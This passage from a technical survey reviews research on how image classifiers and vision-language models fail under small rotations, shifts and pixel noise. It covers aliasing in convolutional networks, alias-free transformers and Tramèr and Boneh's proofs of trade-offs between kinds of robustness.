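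A random transformation lowers the standard MNIST model's accuracy by five points, while the worst of the 775 transformations in the grid lowers it by 73. The losses are 32 and 90 points on CIFAR-10, and 13 and 45 on ImageNet. The MNIST model has the highest accuracy of the three under random transformations, but the ImageNet model has the highest under the worst transformation in the grid.

The ranking changes because the failures are spread differently across images. On an average MNIST digit, only about 5% of transformations fool the model, but roughly three-quarters of the digits have at least one that does. On an average ImageNet photograph, about 17% of transformations fool the model, but about 41% of the photographs it first classifies correctly are still classified correctly under every transformation in the grid. Someone who tested only random rotations would badly overestimate the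 MNIST model's robustness.

### Random crops and the black canvas

Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet crops each image at random every time it is used, so the object appears in varying positions. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without random crops, the ImageNet model's grid accuracy fell from 31.42% to 16.52%. Its accuracy under one random transformation fell by only four points, so an average-case test would have shown little of the effect.

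Training without crops also lowered ImageNet accuracy under rotations alone by 11 points, even though crops never rotate a picture. Varied positions in training apparently give some protection against rotation too. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the combined grid of rotations and shifts is near zero with or without crops, so the benefit isn't visible there. Under shifts alone, removing the crops lowered accuracy by 20 points.

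The standard MNIST model was trained without random crops, so it is fairer to compare it with ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models also trained without them. Among these models, grid accuracy is 26% on MNIST, 17% on ImageNet and 2% on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet no longer has its apparent advantage over MNIST.

The black-canvas results under shifts alone add to the earlier evidence that lost image content is not the main cause of the errors. If it were, accuracy should have risen on both datasets once padding kept the whole picture in view. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 60% to 28% on ImageNet. Lost content may still contribute, but the comparison can't measure how much because the padding also changed what the borders look like.

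### Why the three datasets are hard to compare

The network, picture size and grid spacing change from one dataset to the next, along with the type of picture. On ImageNet, the grid tries only 25 of the 2,401 whole-pixel shifts allowed, which probably makes the model look more robust than it is.

Other differences put ImageNet models at a disadvantage. They choose among 1,000 labels rather than ten, so when the scores change slightly, more wrong labels could overtake the correct one. The black filling at the edges blends into MNIST's black background but leaves visible wedges on photographs. Nobody can correct for all these differences afterward, so the table can't establish that one kind of picture is inherently easier to attack than another.

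Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used one network design, one picture size and one grid. Their ordinary networks had the highest grid accuracy on SVHN's house numbers and the lowest on CIFAR-100. After training on rotated pictures, the same design reached a grid accuracy of 82.60% on SVHN and 58.29% on CIFAR-10, a gap of 24 points, although accuracy on unaltered pictures differed by only four. The content of the dataset therefore matters even when the network design stays the same, but these datasets differ in more than one way.

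### Why convolution does not guarantee shift invariance

Convolutional networks ought to handle shifts well. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so when the image shifts, the map of filter responses shifts with it. Many networks end by averaging each map over all positions, and shifting the map doesn't change the sum $\sum_x r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the response at position $x$. Apart from effects at the borders, such a network would be shift-invariant, meaning that a shift would never change its output.

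Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, attributed the failure of this argument to subsampling, which keeps only some positions of each feature map. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, shrinks the picture by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the argument holds exactly only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

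Subsampling does no harm if the kept positions $x_i$ contain enough information to reconstruct the rest by interpolation:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i),$$

where $B$ is a fixed interpolation curve. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

with a constant $K$. The total over the kept positions is then proportional to the full total, which a shift leaves unchanged. By the sampling theorem, a classic result in signal processing, this works only if there are at least two samples for every cycle of the finest pattern in the map. The striped row 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel gives one sample per cycle, which is too few.

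Engineers usually solve this by blurring before subsampling, which removes the finest patterns. In a neural network, that is not enough. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright point, in the rows 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0:

1. Blurring turns them into 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0.
2. Keeping every second value leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the blur has worked.
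3. Setting every value below 5 to zero leaves 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0, 0. The totals are now 0 and 6.

Networks apply cut-offs like this after most layers, and each one can restore the fine patterns that the blur removed. In Azulay and Weiss's tests of networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time for small images placed on a black background.

The measurements used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and six pretrained networks, all now old. Moving a crop diagonally by one pixel changed the top label for 5% to 14% of pictures in the tabulated networks. Moving a shrunken picture by one pixel on a black background changed it for 11% to 29%. These figures come from one fixed shift per picture, with no search for a shift that would change the label.

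Azulay and Weiss also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, even for image sizes not used in training, and about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. This is strong evidence that subsampling causes the failures. But both networks were only about 80% accurate, and removing subsampling requires too much computation for large images.

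### How photographers frame their pictures

Random crops show a network each training picture at many positions, so it could in principle learn to ignore shifts despite the subsampling. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns this only for pictures similar to those in the training set. Training rewards correct answers on the training pictures and doesn't require the network to ignore shifts in other pictures.

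The training pictures are also very alike in composition, because photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. A network can classify such a collection perfectly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

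Two results support this explanation. When the pictures pasted onto the black background were close to the size the network was designed for, a one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time. For pictures 100 pixels wide, the rate was about 30% in the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss also scored ordinary test pictures by similarity to their ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

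The second result is a correlation that difficulty could partly explain, because unusual pictures are also harder to classify and low-confidence predictions change more easily. Azulay and Weiss checked this by using one network's confidence to predict the stability of the other networks' predictions. Confidence predicted stability, but apparently less well than similarity to the training pictures did.

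### Models trained on very large collections

If unusual framing is the problem, a much larger and more varied training set might solve it. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation* with open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, trained on a large unlabeled collection. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays fully in view. The model received a 224-pixel crop of each 256-pixel-wide picture. Moving the crop by one pixel drops a line of pixels at one edge and adds one at the opposite edge, much as a slight turn of the camera would.

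Shifman and Weiss recorded two kinds of change when a picture was shifted. The first was a change in the predicted label. The second was a change in the picture's nearest neighbour among 1,300 others of the same class, which they found using the model's features, the list of numbers it computes for a picture before choosing a label. The table gives the share of pictures for which at least one allowed shift caused a change.

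| Model | Accuracy | Neighbour changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 41% | 10% | 25% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 34% | 6% | 14% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% | 43% | 15% | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 38% | 7% | 16% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 10% | 3% | 12% |

The often-quoted figure of about 40% for open-CLIP and DINOv2 is the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour changed after a one-pixel shift. The label changed for only about 15% of pictures with open-CLIP and 7% with DINOv2. All 1,300 candidate neighbours show the same kind of object, so several may be almost equally close, and a tiny change in the features can reorder them. A different neighbour matters for image search or another system built on the features, but it doesn't mean that the classifier made a mistake. The label figures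 are therefore the relevant ones for attacks on a classifier, and they are worst cases. A single random one-pixel shift changed the label for about 6% of pictures with open-CLIP and 2% with DINOv2.

ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, was about as stable as DINOv2. With 1,000 pictures, the difference between 6% and 7% in the table could easily be chance. A huge training set was therefore not necessary for this level of stability. It was also not sufficient, because open-CLIP had one and was less stable. That comparison is a little unfair to open-CLIP, because Shifman and Weiss scored its accuracy by matching pictures to their nearest neighbours instead of training a classifier on its features.

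ConvNeXt-T is a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L, and its label changed for 10% of pictures, compared with 6% for ConvNeXt-L, so size helps. AFC is a version of ConvNeXt-T rebuilt to suppress aliasing. This cut label changes from 10% to 3% and neighbour changes from 41% to 10%, but lowered accuracy by about three points. Its advantage shrinks for larger shifts. For shifts of up to nine pixels, AFC was only slightly more stable than ConvNeXt-L, perhaps because more new content enters the frame and suppressing aliasing can't help with that.

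### The alias-free vision transformer

A vision transformer subsamples in its first step by cutting the picture into patches, often 16 pixels wide. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the content of every patch. The attention step combines information across patches, usually by comparing them with each other, so it passes these changes on.

Michaeli and Soudry avoided both problems in their 2025 redesign of XCiT. They suppressed aliasing where the network shrinks the picture and around its cut-offs, and they kept XCiT's unusual form of attention, which compares features instead of patches. Suppose the network stores its information in two tables, $K$ and $V$, with one row per patch position $n$ and one column per feature. The attention step uses sums such as

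$$(K^\top V)_{ij} = \sum_n K_{ni} V_{nj}.$$

If the image shifts, the rows of both tables move together and the sum stays the same, for the same reason that shifting a response map doesn't change its average.

In the wrap-around test described earlier, rebuilding the smaller network to suppress aliasing cut its loss of accuracy from 19.5 points to 0.6. The larger network still lost 11 points without rebuilding, so suppressing aliasing helped far more than increasing the network's size. An alternative method, which chooses the positions to keep based on the image's content, was perfectly stable under whole-pixel shifts. But when the test included half-pixel shifts, it lost about three points on the larger network, while the alias-free version lost less than one.

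Wrap-around shifts favour the alias-free design because its mathematics is based on shifts of exactly that kind. Michaeli and Soudry therefore also tested shifts of up to six pixels made by moving the crop. Their larger network was again the most stable, ahead of the original XCiT and three other transformers, one of which had more than three times as many parameters. The main drawback was the extra computation, as training took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original XCiT.

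### Positional encodings and rotation

Most transformers also receive a positional encoding, extra numbers that indicate where each patch was in the picture. This encoding is an obvious possible cause of errors on rotated pictures, because rotation moves a picture's content to patches with different encodings.

*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi, 2026) compared two positional encodings in small transformers that were otherwise identical and trained only on upright images. The usual learned encoding assigns a trainable vector to each position, while the similarity-based encoding is computed from how much the patches resemble each other.

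| Test pictures | Angle | Similarity-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 15° | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| Digits | 15° | 86.2% | 66.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 15° | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Shapes | 15° | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Digits | 30° | 56.9% | 34.4% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 30° | 23.8% | 32.8% |
| Shapes | 30° | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Shapes | 45° | 63.5% | 69.8% |

At 15°, the similarity-based encoding did better than the learned encoding on all four datasets, by 6 to 24 points. At larger angles, the learned encoding did better on clothing and shapes. The dataset mattered at least as much as the encoding. At 30°, the same similarity-based network scored 81% on shapes and 24% on clothing.

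Santomauro and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the similarity-based encoding can change under rotation. The proof is about rotating the list of numbers that represents each patch, whereas rotating a picture moves content from one patch to another, so the experiments are the better evidence. The researchers tested each angle separately and did not search for the worst one, and three of the four datasets are computer-drawn.

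Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, did not test rotation but found that transformers trained with any of three kinds of positional encoding held up much better under blur and heavy compression than a transformer with none. The kind of encoding made little difference. Michaeli and Soudry, by contrast, found that removing the encoding from XCiT slightly improved its accuracy, probably because XCiT's convolutions already supply information about position. Removing positional encodings to make networks more stable under shifts could therefore make some of them less robust to other distortions.

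*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reveal a patch's position in the frame, whatever the picture shows. A linear formula could recover the position from DINOv2's features with high accuracy. CLIP, a model of the same family as open-CLIP, had much less of this positional bias. Yet open-CLIP was slightly less stable than DINOv2 under one-pixel shifts, so positional bias is probably not the main reason small shifts change the features.

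### Vision-language models

Many newer systems, called vision-language models, answer questions about a picture in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested seven of these models with eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels and two rotations, 30° in each direction. They enlarged the frame for the rotations so that nothing was cut off. The table shows how often at least one shift changed the answer, and how often at least one rotation did. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from 560 pictures.

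| Model | Any of eight shifts | Either rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% |
| InternVL | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 16% |

A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, while at least one of the eight shifts changed it 19% of the time. Some changes after a rotation are legitimate, since the right answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may depend on the angle, but rotation also changed many answers to questions that have nothing to do with orientation. Rotation changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 14% of pictures in a general test set and 26% in a set of scanned documents, where the model has to read text.

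Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this with newer models in *Same Answer, Different Representations* and found similar rates. For Qwen3-VL-2B, at least one shift changed the answer for 17% of pictures, and at least one rotation did so for 17%, though the two groups may overlap. Out of 6,986 rotated pictures, 390 answers went from right to wrong and 262 from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by less than two points. An attacker can choose which version to submit, so the 390 new errors matter more than the small drop in average accuracy.

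Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more stable than smaller ones. Across three model families, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer generally rose with size, for example from 47% to 67% between two sizes of Gemma-3. But those totals include pictures with misleading text written across them, which affected the larger Gemma-3 model much more, so they are weak evidence about rotations and shifts. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' table, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model was more stable than the smaller one.

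Comparing models only by how often their answers change can also make a weak model look better than it is. The most stable model that Wani and colleagues tested, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, answered only 33% of the unaltered questions correctly. More capable models have since replaced most of those in both studies. Neither study used the fine grid or the combined rotations and shifts that were most effective against ordinary classifiers.

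### Which factor explains most

Architecture explains most failures under small shifts. Rebuilding ConvNeXt-T and XCiT to suppress aliasing removed most of these failures. Using larger versions of the same networks removed fewer, and very large training sets gave no clear advantage.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) provides the strongest evidence that scale helps. Across hundreds of pretrained models, larger and more accurate ones tended to respond more consistently to transformations, whatever their architecture, and some transformers did better than convolutional networks. However, the study measured a derivative, which captures how a model's output begins to change under a very slight transformation. The failure of gradient attacks shows that this is a poor guide to the worst case several pixels or degrees away. The study also traced many of the inconsistencies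 to aliasing, which again suggests that architecture matters.

For rotations combined with shifts, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the network design. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, training on rotated pictures raised grid accuracy from about 10% to 58%. Switching to G-ResNet44, a network designed to treat rotated patterns consistently, raised it further to 72%. On SVHN, the rotated pictures added 64 points and the network design added only two. The exception is ImageNet, where random crops nearly doubled grid accuracy, but Engstrom and colleagues gained less than two points by adding random rotations and shifts to the training.

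## Proofs and experiments on whether resistance to pixel noise carries over to rotations

Adversarial training on pixel noise is the most studied way to make a classifier robust, but in experiments it mostly does not help against rotations and shifts. It might be expected to help because a network that no longer relies on faint pixel patterns could rely more on shapes, which survive a small rotation. A proof in a simplified setting shows that resistance to noise can force a classifier to be weak against shifts, though it is less clear how far the proof applies to real photographs.

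### Noise-trained models under rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise, called "noise-trained" below.

| Model | Unaltered | One random transformation | Grid | Shifts only | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 89.80% | 70.98% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% | 34.13% | 72.03% |
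| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% | 59.02% | 20.98% |

Noise training lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20% on MNIST but raised it from 2.80% to 6.02% on CIFAR-10.

The damage on MNIST comes from shifts. The two MNIST models do about equally well under rotations alone, but under shifts alone the noise-trained model is 56 points worse. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a noise-trained MNIST network had learned cut-offs. The strongest filters ignore any pixel value below 0.3, the noise limit used in training. Almost every MNIST pixel is pure black or pure white, so noise of that size rarely pushes a pixel across a cut-off. A shift can turn a black pixel fully white, which the cut-offs don't protect against. This shows that a network can learn to resist noise without learning anything about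 shapes, but it doesn't explain why noise training makes shifts more harmful.

On CIFAR-10, noise training hardly changed spatial robustness. The noise-trained network is 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, so it is fairer to compare the share of each network's correct answers that remain correct under attack. Under the full grid, that share is about 3% for the standard network and 8% for the noise-trained one. Under rotations alone, it is 26% or 27% for both.

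Testing these MNIST networks with gradients would have led to the wrong conclusion that noise training helps slightly. Under the first-order attack, the noise-trained model kept 81.23% accuracy and the standard model 79.84%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack worked much better on the noise-trained network, lowering its accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 62.69% for the standard one. This is probably because noise training makes the loss smoother on photographs, so the gradient is a better guide. Ten random tries still lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy further, to 19.38%.

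Engstrom and colleagues also added $\ell_\infty$ noise on top of rotations and shifts, and found that the drops in accuracy roughly added up. For example, if noise alone lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and a rotation alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. The team took this as a sign that the two attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

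Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one simple kind of data, no classifier can resist both attacks well. Each picture has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features, which play the role of pixels:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\ 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\ 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how informative the features are. The feature $x_0$ is strong because its sign alone usually gives the label. Each of the others is weak, but together they are as informative as $x_0$.

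When $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 200$, $\eta$ is about 0.14. The sign of $x_0$ gives the right label about 98% of the time, and so does the sign of the sum of all 200 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 56% of the time.

The noise attack can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.28. This can move the average of every weak feature from $+0.14$ to $-0.14$, so that the weak features indicate the wrong label. The average of the strong feature, $x_0$, only falls from 1 to 0.72, so a classifier that uses $x_0$ alone errs on less than 8% of attacked pictures.

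The rotation-translation attack targets $x_0$ instead of the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a two-dimensional grid and let the attacker swap $x_0$ with the feature at one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions. Moving the weak features changes nothing, since they all follow the same distribution. A classifier can therefore resist this attack with an error below 5% by ignoring the 49 positions where $x_0$ might be and adding up the remaining features. But that classifier depends entirely on weak features, so noise defeats it.

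A cleverer classifier might try to combine the two approaches. The theorem rules this out. For every classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Always guessing the same label gives an average error of one half, so when $N$ is large, no classifier does much better than guessing. For $\alpha = 2$, $d \ge 200$ and $N = 49$, the average error is at least about 42.5% by numerical estimate, even though a separate classifier for each attack can keep the error under that attack below 10%.

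The proof shows that the two attacks can make pictures with opposite labels look almost the same:

1. Take pictures labelled $+1$ and add noise. Their weak features now point to $-1$, while the strong feature still points to $+1$.
2. Take pictures labelled $-1$. Their weak features already point to $-1$, so the attacker only needs the strong feature to appear to point to $+1$.
3. Swap the strong feature into one of the $N$ positions at random. A single unusual value among $N$ ordinary ones is hard to notice, and the statistical trace it leaves shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$.
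4. A picture with a hidden strong feature of $-1$ now looks almost like one with a hidden strong feature of $+1$. The attacker can reverse the hiding as if the value had been $+1$, by moving a value that could pass for it into the central position.

The classifier then receives nearly identical pictures from both groups. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to about 100%.

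The argument depends on the strong feature being a single number that can be identified only by its position. In a photograph, a cat's ear keeps its shape when it moves, and a network can detect that shape anywhere in the image. Real rotations also move all the pixels together instead of swapping two values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, whereas the weak features are independent. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data is much simpler than real images and doesn't necessarily show that such failures are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the features in their model.

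### Training on both attacks at once

If the theorem described real images closely, a network trained against both attacks would do little better than chance. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on MNIST, with noise of up to 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 4/255, half the usual limit. They used the same limits on rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues. At each training step, they made a noisy copy of each image and a rotated and shifted copy, then trained the network on whichever had the higher loss. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images. "Either" counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

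| Trained on | MNIST, noise | MNIST, rotation and shift | MNIST, either | CIFAR-10, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 65.7% |

The jointly trained network scored 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 in the "either" column. A network that matched both specialists, and whose failures under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible, would score 91.4% and 71.0%. With 1,000 test images, chance can account for two or three points, so the shortfall is clear on MNIST and fairly convincing on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the jointly trained network's spatial robustness was nine points below the spatial specialist's, and its robustness to noise was two points below the noise specialist's.

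So the trade-off exists on real images but is far milder than in the theorem. The jointly trained MNIST network averages 87.6% accuracy under the two attacks, whereas the estimated maximum for the simplified data is about 57.5%. The comparison is rough because the two settings have different parameters, but real digits evidently contain features that survive both attacks.

The joint network also often fails on the same digits under noise and rotation. If the two kinds of failure were independent, its accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can choose either attack would be about 77% instead of 83.8%. Some digits are easy to classify whatever the attacker does, and others are vulnerable to both attacks.

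On CIFAR-10, part of the shortfall seems to come from the training method. The rotated images have black corners, so a program could detect these and send rotated images to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would match the specialists' average accuracy under the two attacks, about 77%, whereas their jointly trained networks reached only 72% to 73%. The joint networks classified every training image correctly under attack, so they could fit the task but did not generalise well to new images.

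*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) later found a similar shortfall when it compared several ways of training on noise and spatial changes. Alternating between the attacks was critical for balancing them, it found, but even its best method did not match specialised networks, except against an attack that applied noise and a rotation-translation to the same picture.

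### Attackers who mix noise and rotation

A network that resists pixel noise and spatial changes separately may still fail when an attacker combines smaller amounts of both. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by letting the attacker rotate an image by up to $30\beta$ degrees, shift it by up to $3\beta$ pixels and add noise of up to $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the limit for noise alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the limits are 15°, 1.5 pixels and noise of 2/255. The attack tries random rotations and shifts within the limits, runs a gradient attack for noise on each of them and keeps the result that is worst for the network.

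| Dataset | Attacks | Attacker picks one | Attacker may mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ noise and $\ell_1$ noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing noise with rotations lowers the jointly trained networks' accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, while mixing two kinds of noise lowers it by only three. The attacker has to give up some noise for every degree of rotation, yet the mixture still does more damage than either change alone. Engstrom and colleagues' combined attack was bound to do more damage because it used the full limits for both changes.

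A linear classifier shows why two kinds of noise do not reinforce each other. Suppose that the classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign. If the attacker mixes the noise patterns $r_1$ and $r_2$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot \big(\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2\big) = \beta\,(w \cdot r_1) + (1-\beta)\,(w \cdot r_2).$$

This is a weighted average of the changes the two patterns would cause at full strength, so it can't exceed the larger change. Networks behave roughly linearly close to an image, which fits the small effect in the table.

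Rotations and shifts do not follow this rule, because half a shift may do as much damage as a whole one. In Tramèr and Boneh's simplified data, let one unit be the most that noise alone can lower the correct label's score. Suppose the score is 1.1 units and the most harmful swap also lowers it by one unit, so neither attack succeeds alone. If that swap is with the nearest position, it uses only two of the 49 positions in the budget, or about 4%. The attacker can use the remaining 96% for noise, which lowers the score by 1.96 units in total and changes the label. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing the attacks is strictly stronger than choosing one of them for any linear classifier on their data that gives every weak feature a positive weight and the strong feature a larger one.

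The exact losses depend on how the budget converts degrees of rotation into noise. There is no natural conversion, and the proportional rule is used for convenience. Even so, the results mean that testing noise and rotation separately will overstate how well a network resists an attacker who can combine them.

### How training on one norm affects the others

Resistance to one kind of pixel noise often fails to carry over to another, so the problem isn't unique to rotations. One reason appears in the strong-and-weak model, where an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a limit of 2 can move the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but reversing all 200 weak features would take a limit of about 57. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier on this data can have an average error below one half across the two attacks.

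Their experiments show how much of this happens on real images. A dash marks a combination that they did not test.

| Dataset and training | Under $\ell_\infty$ | Under $\ell_1$ | Under $\ell_2$ | Under all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
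| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

On MNIST, training on $\ell_1$ noise helps against $\ell_2$ noise and vice versa, but neither helps against $\ell_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, robustness transfers mainly from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_1$-trained network keeps 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, while the $\ell_\infty$-trained one keeps only 16.4% under $\ell_1$ noise. Tramèr and Boneh also cite Kang and colleagues (2019), who found on ImageNet that networks trained on one of these three kinds of noise were not robust to the others.

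The MNIST results would have looked much better without gradient-free attacks. Projected gradient descent with an $\ell_2$ limit left the $\ell_\infty$-trained network 78.1% accurate, but the decision-based Boundary Attack lowered that to 14.0%. The learned cut-offs explain the difference. An $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few black pixels above 0.3, which would change the network's output sharply. But a pixel below the cut-off has zero gradient through those filters, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise.

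This is gradient masking, and it arose from the standard defence, training against a strong first-order attack. It also persisted after training on all three norms. The same cut-offs could help explain why the first-order attack found so few of the rotations and shifts that fool the noise-trained MNIST network. When a picture shifts by a fraction of a pixel, blending gradually brightens a black pixel, and the strongest filters respond only after its brightness passes 0.3. None of the experiments described here tested this explanation directly.

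### Training on "robust features"

Tramèr and Boneh's comparison of norms covers only types of noise, and they tested rotations and shifts only on networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ noise. An experiment by Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, adds some evidence. It builds on a theory by Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed that ordinary images contain two kinds of useful pattern. Robust features, such as pointed ears, are meaningful to people and survive small noise. Non-robust features also predict the label, but they look random to people, and faint noise can reverse them.

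Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only the robust features should predict the labels. Ordinary training on these images gives a network some resistance to $\ell_2$ noise, and Wang and Horne found that the resistance extends to weak $\ell_\infty$ noise. If the non-robust features also caused failures under rotation, training on the altered images should raise grid accuracy.

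It lowered it instead. The table gives the best result for each design. G-ResNet has built-in symmetry under quarter turns and mirror reflections, and a spatial transformer network has a module that estimates the object's pose and corrects for it.

| Network and training | Grid accuracy, original images | Grid accuracy, "robust" images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.28% | 9.88% |
| G-ResNet | 19.36% | 10.78% |
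| Spatial transformer | 19.94% | 10.09% |
| ResNet-50, random rotations in training | 35.42% | 24.53% |
| G-ResNet, random rotations in training | 53.19% | 34.57% |
| Spatial transformer, random rotations in training | 67.47% | 48.64% |

Training on the altered images also reduces accuracy on unaltered test pictures by about ten points, which explains only part of the drop. With random rotations in training, the spatial transformer kept 72% of its correct answers under the grid when trained on original images and 58% when trained on the altered ones.

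Wang and Horne also attacked a network repeatedly during training. The success rate of noise attacks rose slightly in the early stages, as if the network were gradually picking up non-robust features, while the success rate of the grid search stayed between about 89% and 95% throughout. They conclude that the features behind failures under noise do not cause the failures under rotation, and that the cause of the rotation failures remains unknown. Their results come from one dataset and one way of separating the features. But combined with the results from the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, these findings make it unlikely that removing a network's reliance on faint patterns would be enough to protect it from rotations.

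### Whether built-in symmetry weakens resistance to noise

Researchers have also studied whether making a network more stable under rotations and shifts makes it weaker against noise. Much of this work uses equivariant networks, whose internal responses change predictably when the picture rotates or shifts. An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts, apart from subsampling and border effects. Rotation-equivariant networks reuse each filter at several angles, often multiples of 90 degrees.

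Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Studies disagree about how such networks affect robustness to pixel noise.

#### Evidence that invariance has a cost

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two classes, each containing one picture. One picture has a white dot on a grey background, and the other has a black dot. Grey is 0, white is $+1$ and black is $-1$, and each picture has $d$ pixels.

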